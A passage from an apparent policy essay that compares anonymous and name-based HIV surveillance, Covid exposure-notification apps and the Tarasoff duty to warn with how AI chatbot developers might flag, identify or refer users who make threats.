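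British clinics displayed posters and leaflets so that patients could opt out, but hardly anyone did. Public Health England's *Unlinked Anonymous Dried Blood Spot Survey of Newborn Infants* (2015) records 65 objections in England in 2010, when about 396,000 samples were tested. The low number may reflect ignorance more than approval. In a related survey of more than 400 patients at two sexual health clinics, 89% would have agreed to anonymous testing, but 74% wanted to be asked first. One doctor told Kessel and colleagues that it felt "slightly underhand" to fill in the survey form in front of a patient who had just refused an HIV test.

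The British newborn survey also shows that an anonymous count can be detailed. Before any HIV testing, statisticians briefly matched the samples to birth records and added facts such as the mother's age and country of birth. They then permanently removed the link. The survey found HIV in about 2.4% of mothers born in sub-Saharan Africa and 0.04% of those born in Britain, but its files never linked a positive result to a woman's name.

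The newborn survey stopped at the end of 2013, and Public Health England gave no reason when it published the final figures. By then there were fewer undiagnosed infections for the survey to find, because more than 95% of pregnant women were accepting an HIV test, according to Public Health England's *Antenatal screening for infectious diseases in England* (2014). The anonymous method was still useful elsewhere. The Expert Advisory Group on AIDS's *Annual Report 2011* called data from men at sexual health clinics "critical" to estimating undiagnosed infections, at a time when about a quarter of people with HIV in Britain didn't know they had it.

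Public Health England's *Working together to improve the health outcomes for women with HIV* (2019) reports that mother-to-child transmission of HIV in Britain and Ireland has stayed below 0.3% since 2012. The figure may not be strictly comparable with New York's, but it suggests that a country can protect nearly all babies without compulsory named tests at birth if it finds and treats their mothers earlier.

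The same argument has since spread to poorer countries. One of the Americans interviewed by Kessel and colleagues thought it inconsistent for the CDC to support anonymous surveys abroad after giving them up at home. Rennie, Turner and colleagues (2009), in *Conducting Unlinked Anonymous HIV Surveillance in Developing Countries*, defended the method as valuable and ethical in principle, but warned that officials could still use it in questionable ways. Dee, Garcia Calleja and colleagues (2017), in *HIV Surveillance Among Pregnant Women Attending Antenatal Clinics*, report that objections grew as treatment spread. They add that treatment programmes now routinely record test results for the women these surveys cover, so governments have another way to count infections.

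### Covid-19 warnings without names

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google designed a system that could warn people without identifying them to officials. Each phone using the system broadcast a random code over Bluetooth and changed it every 10 to 20 minutes. Nearby phones stored the codes they received for about two weeks. When someone tested positive, the health service let them upload the keys that had generated their phone's codes. Other phones downloaded the keys, checked them against their stored codes, and displayed a warning if they had been close enough to that person's phone for long enough. Officials knew who had tested positive but not who had been near whom, because the matching took place on the phones.

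England and Wales adopted the design in September 2020, after the health service gave up on an app that would have stored contacts centrally. That app had worked badly on iPhones, which restricted its use of Bluetooth in the background. Chris Wymant and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that the replacement had about 16.5 million regular users and had sent roughly 1.7 million warnings by the end of December 2020. They found that about 6% of the people warned later tested positive, similar to the rate among contacts found by human tracers.

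The researchers modelled the effect of the warnings and estimated that the app had prevented about 284,000 infections. When they compared areas where more or fewer people used it, they estimated about 594,000. The true effect is uncertain because areas with many users may have been more careful in other ways, although the comparison tried to allow for this, and because nobody could follow the people who received warnings to see whether they stayed at home. In Washington State, which used the same technology, Courtney Segal and colleagues estimated that it prevented about 5,500 cases in the first four months.

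In May 2020 the Washington Post reported health officials' complaints that the system wouldn't give their contact tracers the names of people exposed or the places where infections had happened. Without a name, a tracer couldn't phone someone to check that they had understood the warning, or to ask about an outbreak at work. In England the police could enforce isolation after a call from a tracer but not after an app warning. Anonymity also cost some users money, because until December 2020 people on low incomes who isolated after an app warning couldn't claim the £500 that the government paid to those reached by a tracer.

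Officials also couldn't easily change their approach, because Apple and Google had set limits on the public health programme that an elected government could not alter. In April 2021 the companies blocked an update to the English and Welsh app that would have asked infected users to share a list of places where they had checked in. England kept its human tracers throughout, so the limits did less harm than they would have if the app had been its only system.

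### What a useful treatment changes

Both cases suggest that the argument for unlinkable data weakens once somebody can help the person the data came from. The HIV surveys were easiest to defend when a diagnosis brought stigma and little else. After 1994, officials needed to give women another way to learn their status, as Britain did, or explain why they had chosen not to find out which women were infected. The Covid app avoided part of this problem because it could warn people without going through an official. A chatbot can similarly show a crisis line to a user who mentions suicide without telling any employee who that user is.

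An anonymous count can also remain useful after named testing begins, because it shows what named testing misses. Anthropic uses Clio to check its classifiers for the same reason. Developers could also follow the example of New York's 1990 meeting by publishing in advance the conditions under which they would start identifying users for a particular kind of harm. New York's legislature acted before settling whether all four conditions had been met, but the list gave both sides something specific to argue about.

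The comparison is weaker for referrals to the police. A woman who learned that she had HIV could get treatment for herself and protect her baby, even if she also risked losing her partner or her job. The man in the warehouse example may get a visit from armed officers and a criminal charge. He might benefit if somebody talks him out of an attack that would have ruined his life too, but the referral mainly protects the managers he threatened. Most referrals therefore have to be justified by the danger to other people rather than by a duty to help the person identified.

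An HIV test is also far more reliable than a reviewer's reading of a chat. In the results that Tavakoli and colleagues analysed, only 19 of the 4,018 newborns whom New York referred for follow-up had false positives. Further tests could clear both mother and baby, but no laboratory test can show that someone who wrote a threat never meant it.

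## Did reporting HIV cases by name drive people away from testing?

Officials couldn't contact people from the anonymous surveys, but clinics giving ordinary HIV tests usually knew who their patients were. During the 1990s, American states disagreed about whether clinics should identify those patients to the health department. In name-based reporting, the department receives the patient's name in confidence, while in code-based reporting it receives a code built from personal details.

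The evidence suggests that, despite opponents' predictions, few people stopped getting tested because HIV cases were reported by name, at least where they could still take a test anonymously. Early studies also found little sign that reporting names got patients into treatment sooner or helped warn their partners, the two benefits supporters had promised.

### Why the states disagreed

States had reported AIDS, the late stage of HIV infection, by name almost from the start. The American Civil Liberties Union's *HIV Surveillance and Name Reporting* (1997) says this caused little controversy because AIDS patients were mostly in medical care already and usually died quickly. Someone with HIV but no symptoms might live another ten years, and had a job, a home and health insurance to lose.

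From 1996, new drugs delayed AIDS, so AIDS figures became a worse guide to where the virus was spreading. CDC, the federal disease control agency, set out its position in December 1999 in *Guidelines for National Human Immunodeficiency Virus Case Surveillance*, by Fleming, Ward and colleagues. In 25 states that already reported HIV by name, people aged 13 to 24 made up 14% of new HIV diagnoses but only 3% of new AIDS diagnoses. A state that counted only AIDS would have missed most of the infections among its young people.

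The ACLU accepted that the case for counting HIV infections might have grown stronger, but denied that counting them required names. Supporters of reporting by name replied that health departments use names for most infectious diseases. The National Academies explain that officials often have to contact patients to find the source of an infection and other people who may need treatment, and that names also make it easier to remove duplicate reports.

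Opponents of name reporting expected gay men, people who injected drugs, and Black and Latino patients with reason to distrust the government to stay away from clinics. They also doubted officials could keep the names secret. Thieves had stolen a computer containing the names of 60 people with AIDS from a Sacramento health office. In October 1997, 27 states reported HIV by name, but they had only 24% of the country's AIDS cases because the states with the largest epidemics had not adopted the policy.

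### How a code worked

Maryland and Texas began using the same 12-digit code in 1994. It combined the last four digits of the patient's Social Security number, the date of birth, a digit for race or ethnicity and a digit for sex. *The Maryland Lesson* (ACLU, 1997) gives the example of a Black man born on 4 February 1952 whose Social Security number ended in 1234. His code was 123402045221.

In Maryland, the doctor worked out the code and sent it to the laboratory with the request for a test. If the result was positive, the laboratory reported the code to the state. Staff there converted the names in the state's AIDS register into codes and looked for a match. A code without a match belonged to somebody with HIV who, as far as the state knew, had not developed AIDS. Staff could phone the doctor to ask how the patient had probably become infected. The doctor had to keep a record linking each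 code to a patient's file, and the state received a name only if the patient turned out to be ill enough to report.

The code protected the man's identity less than it appeared to, because anyone with access to the register who knew his birthday, race and four digits could work out his code and look him up. The state relied on being able to do this for its own matching.

The Social Security digits mattered most for telling people apart. In a register of 10,000 people born at an even rate over 30 years, about 4,600 pairs would share a date of birth. Adding four random digits would cut that to about half a pair on average. Without those digits, staff often couldn't tell whether two reports described one patient or two.

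### Maryland, Texas and San Francisco

Those were the digits that doctors and laboratories left out most often. CDC's *Evaluation of HIV Case Surveillance Through the Use of Non-Name Unique Identifiers* (1998), a joint study with the two states, found them missing from 22% of Maryland's reports and 34% of Texas's. About 71% of Maryland's 9,971 reports had a complete code, as did 62% of Texas's 16,119. But Texas had already set aside about 7,000 paper reports with at least three missing elements, and including them lowers its share to about 43%.

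The researchers then searched the HIV reports with complete codes for AIDS patients who had first tested positive between July 1995 and June 1996. They found 50% of Maryland's patients and 26% of Texas's. In other evaluations, name-based systems had been 74% to 97% complete. Reports were also difficult to trace back to patients. Texas staff tried to trace 765 reports and succeeded with 60%. In nine Maryland counties, only 32 of 72 doctors and clinics kept the record that the state required. CDC added that these records created extra lists of people with HIV that could be leaked.

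According to CDC, 52% of positive results from Maryland's public test sites appeared in the state's coded reports. ACLU left out samples from one large laboratory that had reported nothing during the study and got 76.5%, close to the 79% to 90% it cites for Alabama and Arizona, which used names. ACLU was right to object to counting that laboratory, because a laboratory that ignores the law won't report names either. But the comparison still made the code look better than it was, because counsellors at the test sites recorded complete codes for 94% of positive results, far more than Maryland achieved overall.

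Codes also had less support from CDC, which paid states to set up name-based reporting but refused Maryland's requests for money to run its code system in 1995, 1996 and 1997. Maryland's AIDS director thought $100,000 would make the codes as accurate as the state's AIDS register. The director also questioned how much accuracy the state needed, since counting 200 infected women instead of 220 wouldn't change its plans. Texas went back to names at the start of 1999. Sharon Melville of the Texas health department says in Relias Media's *Washington state adopts unique identifiers for reporting, tracking of HIV infection* that the data from codes were still not good enough after three years.

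San Francisco got better results with a system that accepted partial codes as well as complete ones, which Schwarcz, Hsu and colleagues (2002) describe in *Evaluation of a non-name-based HIV reporting system in San Francisco*. The system correctly matched 95% of records from the same person, even when up to half the code's elements were missing. It kept apart 99% of records from different people when the codes were complete, and 96% when they weren't. Laboratories at a county hospital and a health insurer's clinics reported nearly nine cases in ten. The results suggest that Maryland and Texas lost some cases by requiring all 12 digits, although two institutions in a study are easier to supervise than every doctor in a state.

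Maryland improved too. Fleming and colleagues mention a later state evaluation, based on a public test site, in which reporting was 88% complete. The studies in this table measured completeness in different ways, so small differences mean little:

| Reporting system | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Texas, codes, 1994–1996 | 26% |
| Maryland, codes, 1994–1996 | 50% |
| Maryland, codes, test sites only, without the laboratory that failed to report | 76.5% |
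| Maryland, codes, later state evaluation | 88% |
| San Francisco, codes, two institutions | 87% and 89% |
| Name-based systems, several evaluations | 74% to 97% |
| CDC's minimum standard from 1999 | 85% |

Some name-based systems would have failed CDC's standard as well. ACLU complained that CDC never explained where the 85% came from.

### Did people avoid the test?

CDC and six state health departments compared the number of HIV tests at public sites in the year before each state introduced HIV reporting and the year after. Fleming and colleagues report that testing rose in four states and fell in two, and neither fall was statistically significant. The changes ranged from a drop of 10.5% in Louisiana to a rise of 62.8% in Tennessee, so other influences on testing were probably much stronger than the reporting rule. Testing fell more sharply in some groups, including people who injected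 drugs, among whom it fell by 34% in Michigan and 15% in Louisiana but rose in three of the other states.

The ACLU's *Comments on CDC Draft Guidelines for National HIV Case Surveillance* (1999) objected that the study had no comparison with states that didn't report names. If testing was rising everywhere, it could have risen in Tennessee even if the new rule put some people off. The ACLU also pointed out that most of the states had kept anonymous testing.

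Surveys of what people said they would do found a larger effect. For CDC's *HIV Testing Among Populations at Risk for HIV Infection*, interviewers in nine states approached gay men in bars, people who injected drugs on the street, and heterosexuals at clinics for sexually transmitted diseases. They asked 2,370 people who had tested negative or never had a test how likely they were to get tested in the next year under different rules:

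| Rule described to the respondent | Likely to get tested |
|---|---|
| Anonymous test, no report to the health department | 84% |
| No anonymous test, and no report | 72% |
| No anonymous test, report by code | 73% |
| No anonymous test, report by name | 61% |

Judging by these answers, reporting by name deterred about one person in eight from testing, while reporting by code deterred nobody. But the interviewer had just described the rule, and most people didn't know their own state's rule. In states that reported by name, only 19% knew it. Among people who had never been tested, 19% gave worry about their name as one reason, but only 2% gave it as the main reason, compared with 25% who were mainly afraid of the result.

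Untested gay men were more concerned about name reporting. In states that reported names, 35% of them gave this concern as a reason for not getting tested, compared with 11% elsewhere. The share who called it their main reason was no higher in the name-reporting states. Name reporting seems to have given many men who were already putting off a test another reason to do so.

The ACLU's review collected more alarming figures. In one study, over 60% of people who had taken an anonymous test said they wouldn't have done so if officials had received their names. After South Carolina ended anonymous testing, the number of gay and bisexual men getting tested dropped by 51%. When Oregon introduced anonymous tests, demand rose by 125%. These figures strongly support offering anonymous tests, but they are much weaker evidence against reporting the results of named ones, because a state can do both.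 The ACLU answered that 11 states had adopted name-based reporting and abolished anonymous tests.

New York still offered anonymous tests after its name-based reporting law took effect in June 2000. *Name-based HIV reporting doesn't deter testing* (Rauscher, 2008) describes a study of testing before and after the law. James Tesoriero and colleagues at the state health department found no fall in testing at public sites or among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Testing in pregnancy kept rising. The data covered only about 22% of the state's tests and left out most private doctors. The researchers also interviewed 761 people at high risk in four cities outside New York City. Only 26% knew that the state received names, and 5% gave name reporting as a reason for avoiding or delaying a test.

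Together, the studies suggest that reporting by name deterred a small number of people from testing, probably more gay men than others. But the effect may have been small partly because few people knew about the rule. A well-publicised leak or prosecution could have changed that.

### What officials did with the names at first

Reporting by name also helped less than supporters had hoped. In *Name-based surveillance and public health interventions for persons with HIV infection*, Osmond, Bindman and colleagues (1999) looked at what happened to patients after a positive test. They interviewed close to 2,000 people in eight states who had recently developed AIDS, according to *New Study Finds No Clear Evidence of Benefits* (1999), an announcement from UCSF, the lead researcher's university. Five of the eight states reported HIV by name.

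Patients in the five states with name-based reporting didn't get medical care any sooner than patients in the other states. Relias Media's *Impact of name-based HIV reporting is 'exaggerated,' suggests new study* reports that 66% of them had sought care within two months of a positive test, compared with 67% in the other states. After a year, the figures were 81% and 86%. A call from the health department didn't get patients into care sooner either.

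In the name-reporting states, people who had tested anonymously told an average of 3.85 sexual or needle-sharing partners themselves. For those who had given their names, the average was 3.80, including partners the health department reached for them. Osmond thought people were naming the partners they would have told anyway. Only 8.6% of patients who had delayed care mentioned fears about name reporting, and none called them the main reason, so those fears also seemed exaggerated.

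The study can't show whether reporting by name kept people from getting tested, because it included only people who had tested positive before developing AIDS and left out anyone who had avoided the test until falling ill. It also covers people diagnosed before the new drugs were widely used, when officials had less to offer them.

Part of the explanation may be that health departments didn't follow up most of the names. *HIV partner notification in the United States* reports that in 22 large metropolitan areas with HIV reporting, health departments interviewed only 32% of 20,353 people newly reported with HIV. It took about 14 interviews on average to find one new infection, with a range of 1 to 196. Fourteen interviews seem worthwhile to find somebody who doesn't know they need treatment, so the programme may have been useful where officials ran it.

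A much later study, *Disease Surveillance, Mortality and Race* (Kristensen and Sharp, 2021), is more favourable to name-based reporting. States adopted the policy at different times between 1985 and 2008, so the study could compare states that had adopted it with states that hadn't yet. In data from 42 states up to 1995, each additional year of name-based reporting was associated with about 1.2 fewer AIDS cases and 0.6 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, both reductions of more than a tenth from the average.

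The effects may be too large and too fast for reporting to explain them. Before there was effective treatment, AIDS took about ten years to develop after infection, so preventing infections should have had little effect on deaths for a decade. Yet the estimated effect on deaths turned negative one year after a state adopted name reporting. The early adopters also had smaller populations and less AIDS to begin with. When Kristensen and Sharp controlled for how rich the states were, the effect on AIDS cases was no longer statistically significant, though a smaller effect remained when they included all their controls. For the years after 1996, they found no clear effect on deaths overall but still found one among Black Americans.

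### Anonymous tests and names that expire

CDC's main compromise was to keep anonymous test sites open alongside name-based reporting. Patients at these sites received a number instead of giving their name, so nobody could report them. They entered the state's records only if they later saw a doctor under their own name.

In a sample of 835 new AIDS cases cited in the ACLU's review, people who had tested anonymously had spent an average of 918 days in HIV care before developing AIDS, compared with 531 days for those who had given their names. Anonymity may not explain the gap, because many people took a named test only after they became ill, while those who sought an anonymous test had usually recognised their risk earlier. The CDC made anonymous testing a condition of its prevention grants but exempted states whose laws forbade it, and the ACLU called the condition toothless.

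Washington State limited how long officials could keep names. From September 1999, laboratories sent the state named results, and officials could use the names to offer services and help contact partners. After 90 days, they had to destroy the identifying details of people without symptoms, leaving only a code. Jack Jourdan, who helped design the system, said it provided what public health needed but not everything public health ought to have. For example, staff could no longer follow how long people with HIV lived, or easily trace someone who had moved to another state. The limit was also open to interpretation. Officials in one county believed they could keep names indefinitely for patients they thought likely to infect others.

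CDC offered states another safeguard, which used two encryption keys. A state would encrypt its names with one key and could read them only with a second, which CDC would hold. Federal law would forbid CDC to release that key if the state planned to use the names for anything except public health. Police or legislators in the state therefore could not get the names by pressuring the health department alone.

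### How federal money settled the argument

In 1999 CDC recommended reporting HIV cases by name but agreed to fund any system that met its standards. By that November, 34 states reported at least some cases by name, while four others and Puerto Rico used codes. *CDC guidelines for HIV surveillance support call for name-based reporting* (2000) reports that Helene Gayle, who ran CDC's HIV centre, said people should decide what was best for the epidemic in their own state.

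That flexibility didn't last. In July 2005 CDC wrote publicly that the country needed a "single, accurate system", as Los Angeles Times' *California May Start Tracking HIV Patients by Name* reported. The federal Ryan White programme, which paid for the care of people with HIV who couldn't afford it, now based its grants partly on how many cases each state had. KFF Health News' *All U.S. States To Begin Names-Based Reporting of HIV Cases* reported in 2007 that the formula counted HIV cases only from states that reported them by name.

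In the 1990s, California's governor vetoed a bill to report HIV cases by code instead of by name. Regina Aragon of the San Francisco AIDS Foundation, which had lobbied for the bill, told POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that the science on deterrence was inconclusive but she expected name reporting to deter high-risk groups from testing. The state later adopted codes, and officials complained that they couldn't monitor the epidemic accurately. Then the state risked losing more than $50 million in federal funds, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Assembly Agrees to Update HIV Tracking*. Name-based reporting began on 17 April 2006. Stanford CIS (2006) noted that leading health groups had dropped their opposition because of the money and because other states had switched to names without a drop in testing.

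Washington had switched a month earlier. Maryland followed in April 2007, and Hawaii and Vermont completed the set in the spring of 2008.

States had some good reasons to choose names. Code-based reporting had missed many cases in ordinary clinics, and testing hadn't collapsed where states reported names. Illinois, Maine, Massachusetts and Puerto Rico had also each created a different code, so a patient who moved between them could be counted twice, which is a problem for a programme that distributes money according to the number of patients.

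But a single national code might have solved that problem too, and nobody tested one fairly. The studies hadn't shown that a well-run code system was inadequate or that reporting by name got patients into care sooner. Choosing names was defensible on the evidence, but funding rules left states no practical alternative. Maryland is the clearest example. It had used codes for 13 years, and they eventually exceeded CDC's standard in at least one evaluation. In 1997 it said it had no plans to change, but it gave up codes in the year its coded cases stopped counting towards its grant.

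### New uses for old names

Gayle also said in 2000 that states should assure the public that they stored names only to avoid counting anyone twice. Some health departments were already doing more with the names. In North Carolina, a state officer interviewed people reported with HIV or syphilis, if they agreed, and recorded identifying details of their partners. *Investigating A Sexual Network of Black Men* describes how researchers later used such records to map a network of infections.

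Better drugs gave officials a reason to go further. The Federal Register's *Surveillance of HIV/AIDS Related Events Among Persons Not Receiving Care* (2005) announced federal funding for surveys of people who had HIV but weren't in treatment. In the 2010s the CDC began promoting a programme called Data to Care. Laboratories already reported each patient's routine blood results to the state, so a long gap in the results suggested the patient had stopped seeing a doctor. Staff then phoned or visited to help the patient return to care.

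Some of the people on these lists had moved, had died or were getting care elsewhere. But in a randomised trial in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Philadelphia, patients whom health workers actively contacted were more likely to return to a clinic within 90 days. Osmond's study did not find this benefit in the 1990s, and a state that had destroyed its names after 90 days couldn't have provided it.

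Molecular cluster tracking has been more controversial. Doctors often have a laboratory sequence a patient's virus to choose drugs that will work. The laboratory sends the sequence to the health department, where software compares it with others. HIV mutates quickly, so two very similar sequences suggest closely connected infections. If a group of similar sequences grows fast, officials contact the patients and their partners and offer tests and treatment. CDC made this tracking a condition of its funding for health departments in 2018.

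Patients agree to the sequencing for their own treatment, and nobody normally asks them whether the state may also use the results to map who might have infected whom. Organisations of people with HIV objected to this, and in 2022 the president's advisory council on HIV/AIDS called on CDC to change its guidance to account for consent and the risk of prosecution. Many states make it a crime for people with HIV to have sex without disclosing it. Similar sequences can't prove that one person infected another, since both may have caught the virus from someone else, but a prosecutor or jury might not understand this.

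Health records have already been used to help enforce such laws. The sociologist Trevor Hoppe interviewed local health officials in Michigan and found that some used testing and partner records to look for people who might be breaking the state's disclosure law. In 1997 officials in Chautauqua County, New York, got a judge's permission to publish the name and photograph of a man several infected young women had identified as a partner.

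It is unclear whether prosecutions put people off testing. *Nondisclosure prosecutions and population health outcomes* found no significant change in testing among gay and bisexual men after the Ottawa police publicised charges against people accused of not disclosing their HIV. The researchers warned that people have many conflicting reasons to get tested, so an unchanged total might not reveal much. The charges also didn't depend on health department records, so the study can't show how patients would react if a department gave their test results to the police.

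### What changes when the subject is a chatbot user

A developer that keeps data linkable for one purpose may be tempted, as the health departments were, to use it for others. Data kept to enforce bans could later be used for referrals, or to meet demands that nobody had thought of when users signed up. Washington's 90-day rule shows how a developer could limit such reuse in advance. The developer could delete the link between most flags and accounts after a fixed period and keep it longer only for the most serious cases. Data to Care shows the kind of beneficial use that this limit might prevent.

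Codes would probably work worse for AI developers than they did in Maryland. Several companies could try to recognise each other's banned users without exchanging names by comparing codes made from e-mail addresses and phone numbers. Maryland's codes failed mainly because people left out digits. Patients seldom had a reason to give a false date of birth and needed their doctor to be able to find them, whereas a banned user who wants to return has a strong reason to give a new e-mail address or phone number. Accepting incomplete codes, as San Francisco did, could help with careless mistakes, but loosening the match enough to catch deliberate changes would also link innocent people to strangers' records.

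Misusers can also escape monitoring more easily than people with HIV can escape being reported. Someone with HIV who avoids the health department still needs treatment, and any clinic in the state will report them. But if one chatbot developer bans a misuser, they can use another company's service or run a model at home, where nobody reports anything.

The anonymous test site is an even poorer model for chatbots. People who test anonymously learn whether they have HIV, which helps them and may protect their partners, so health officials want them to test even if no one records their names. An untraceable chatbot account would help many people with embarrassing questions, but it would be just as useful to the man in the warehouse example.

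The HIV studies also give developers little reassurance that reporting won't deter users. Health departments worked under confidentiality laws, and federal law barred CDC from releasing its HIV records for use in criminal cases. For most patients, the worst result of a report was an awkward call from a health worker, and the test could lead to life-saving treatment. By contrast, a developer that refers a user to the police deliberately gives them what the user wrote. People who already fear that a chatbot company reads their messages have less to gain from confiding in the chatbot than patients have from an HIV test, and more to lose if the company reports them.

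## Does a duty to warn prevent violence, and should it bind AI developers?

Since the 1970s, American psychotherapists have faced much the same problem as a chatbot reviewer who reads a threat. In many states they have a duty to warn, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. There is no good evidence that this duty prevents violence, and the best-known study of it found that homicides rose in states that imposed it. That study has serious weaknesses, but lawmakers still have little reason to assume that a similar duty on AI developers would save lives.

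### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues agreed that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation. Moore told the campus police, first in person and then in a letter.

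Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The hospital's head of psychiatry then asked for the letter back, ordered staff to destroy Moore's notes, and stopped any further attempt to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and he killed her on 27 October, soon after she returned.

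Her parents sued the university, the therapists and the police, and lost in the lower courts. The California Supreme Court revived the case in December 1974 in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974). The judges held that therapists who know, or should know, that a warning is essential must give it. They also allowed the claim against the police, reasoning that the bungled detention might have made Poddar more dangerous because he gave up therapy afterwards.

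Psychiatric associations protested, and the California Supreme Court took the unusual step of rehearing the case. Its second opinion, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), replaced the first. The court dropped the claim against the police and broadened the therapists' duty to warn into a duty to protect. Depending on the case, a therapist might have to warn the victim, tell the police or do something else. The parents accepted that the therapists had told the police, but the court let them argue that this wasn't enough. It didn't decide whether the therapists had been negligent.

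### What the court required

Under the 1976 ruling, a therapist owes the duty only if there is a special relationship, a serious danger of violence and a foreseeable victim. The special relationship matters because American law doesn't normally require people to control a stranger's behaviour or warn others about it. The court held that treating a patient creates such a relationship, even if the therapist has never met the victim.

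A therapist who owes the duty must take reasonable care, which the court measured by what competent members of the profession would do. Being wrong in hindsight doesn't amount to negligence. Therapists don't always have to question a patient or investigate to identify the victim, but they may be liable if they could have done so with "a moment's reflection".

Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that the case could go ahead, but only because Poddar's therapists had predicted violence. He objected to holding therapists liable for dangers they "should have" predicted, since psychiatrists were bad at predicting violence.

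Justice William Clark, joined by one colleague, went further and argued that the duty would increase violence. He expected some people to avoid treatment and others to hide their violent thoughts, and he thought therapists who reported a patient would destroy the trust that made treatment work. Since therapists couldn't tell which threats were real, he argued, they would protect themselves by warning too often or by committing harmless patients. Clark cited 989 patients whom psychiatrists had considered too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. In the first year after a court decision forced the state to move them to such hospitals, only seven committed or threatened acts serious enough to send them back.

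The majority called such forecasts of harm to therapy speculative. Psychiatrists had made a similar prediction in an earlier case about court testimony, and the judges saw no sign that it had come true. They accepted that therapists would give some unnecessary warnings but considered this "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that other warnings might save.

### How later courts and legislatures changed the duty

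Courts soon limited the duty to identifiable victims. *Warning Third Parties* (Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, 1993) traces the main cases. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn. It reasoned that the county would have had to warn the general public, which would have done little good and harmed the offender's rehabilitation.

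A federal court in Colorado applied similar reasoning in *Brady v. Hopper* (1983), a suit against the psychiatrist of John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan and three other people. The court said a patient must state a threat against an identifiable victim.

Other courts widened the duty. In *Jablonski v. United States* (1983), a patient had made no specific threat, but a federal appeals court held that his psychiatrist should have obtained his old medical records. Those records described violence against his former wife, which suggested that his girlfriend was in danger. In *Hedlund v. Superior Court* (1983), California's highest court held that therapists could be liable to a threatened woman's young child, who was with her when the patient shot her. But in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend the duty to suicide.

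A California law that took effect in 1986 brought the duty closer to Mosk's version. It made therapists liable only if a patient had told them of a serious threat of physical violence against a "readily identifiable" victim. They could meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Since 2013 the law has required them only to protect the victim. *No duty to warn in California* explains that warning the victim and the police still gives a therapist immunity, but that a therapist who chooses another reasonable course isn't liable unless somebody proves it was negligent.

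Many states allow therapists to disclose a threat but don't require them to. In Texas, for example, a therapist who says nothing doesn't breach any duty to the victim. Law professor Anat Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty, 17 that only permit disclosure and four with neither in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026). *The Tarasoff Rule* lists 34 mandatory states, 23 by statute and 11 through court decisions. The counts differ partly because it isn't always clear whether a court has created a duty or only suggested that it might.

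Therapists can also be held liable for giving a warning. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* mentions a psychiatrist whom a court held liable for breaching confidentiality this way. Permission to disclose protects therapists from such suits, while a duty to warn also exposes them to suits for staying silent. AI developers that choose to refer users to the police are in a similar position to therapists in states that permit warnings but don't require them.

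### What therapists reported

Surveys suggest the ruling changed how therapists worked. Daniel Givelber and colleagues found that 86% of the psychologists they surveyed knew about it. In Toni Pryor Wise's 1978 survey, a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In 1987, 872 therapists answered a postal survey by Rosenhan and colleagues, and about 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to share sensitive information.

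The surveys record therapists' impressions of their patients, and the therapists had a reason to dislike the ruling. They also couldn't report on people who had stayed away from therapy. The surveys are reasonable evidence that some patients held back, but they don't show whether any of those patients became violent as a result.

Warnings also helped victims less than the judges may have hoped. *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim* reports interviews with 46 trainee psychiatrists in San Francisco, 22 of whom had given such a warning. In almost half of the cases, the trainee couldn't reach the intended victim and told only the police. Almost three quarters of the victims they did reach already knew about the threat. Tarasoff, who apparently didn't know, seems to have been unusual, though a warning from a professional may still persuade somebody to take a known threat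 seriously.

Police may not be well prepared for these calls either. *A 20-year follow-up survey of police officers' experience with Tarasoff warnings* (2022) found no significant change in how much Michigan police knew about policies on such warnings since a survey published in 2000.

### The study that found more homicides

The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) reported in *Doing Their Duty* that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicide rates by about 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year. An earlier version, in the doctoral dissertation *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), presents the methods and tables at length.

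States imposed the duty at different times, so Edwards could compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law changed, using death certificates from 1981 to 2003. The comparison adjusts for nationwide changes from year to year, each state's own trend, and dozens of other influences, including unemployment, police spending and cocaine use.

Edwards's explanation is close to Clark's prediction. Therapists who could face a lawsuit have a reason to tell patients about the law at the start of treatment. Patients may then keep violent thoughts to themselves or stop coming, and some therapists may turn away risky patients or avoid asking about violence. Some people who might have calmed down with treatment therefore go without it, and a few of them kill someone.

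The table gives the dissertation's main estimates. Each pair of figures comes from counting a law either from the year it passed or from its first full year:

| Type of law | Change in all homicides | Change in homicides not committed by strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory duty, all kinds | +6% and +5% | +13% and +10% |
| Mandatory duty from a court ruling | +11% and +7% | +24% and +20% |
| Mandatory duty from a statute | +6% and +6% | +13% and +11% |
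| Courts had only hinted at a duty | −3% and −3% | −16% and −18% |
| Permission to disclose | 0% and +1% | +6% and +2% |

The larger effect on killings by people the victim knew fits the theory, because patients usually threaten people they know. Edwards found no sign that homicides had started rising before the laws passed. The laws also had no consistent effect on car theft, larceny or robbery, so they don't seem to have merely coincided with a general rise in crime.

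But the effect looks too large. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, their killings would have had to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. Edwards replies that the laws may also affect people who would have sought treatment and now don't, which would make the affected group larger. That could explain some of the increase, but the increase still seems large for a rule that many patients may never have heard of.

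The study also has no data on whether people in states with a mandatory duty had less therapy or said less to their therapists, so it can't show that the proposed explanation is right. Of the 32 states that Edwards classes as having imposed or hinted at a duty, 18 did so between 1985 and 1991, while crack cocaine was spreading through American cities. Edwards adjusts for crack, but has to combine drug deaths for some years with federal arrests for others. California adopted its duty before the data begin, so the study has no before-and-after comparison for the state where the rule started.

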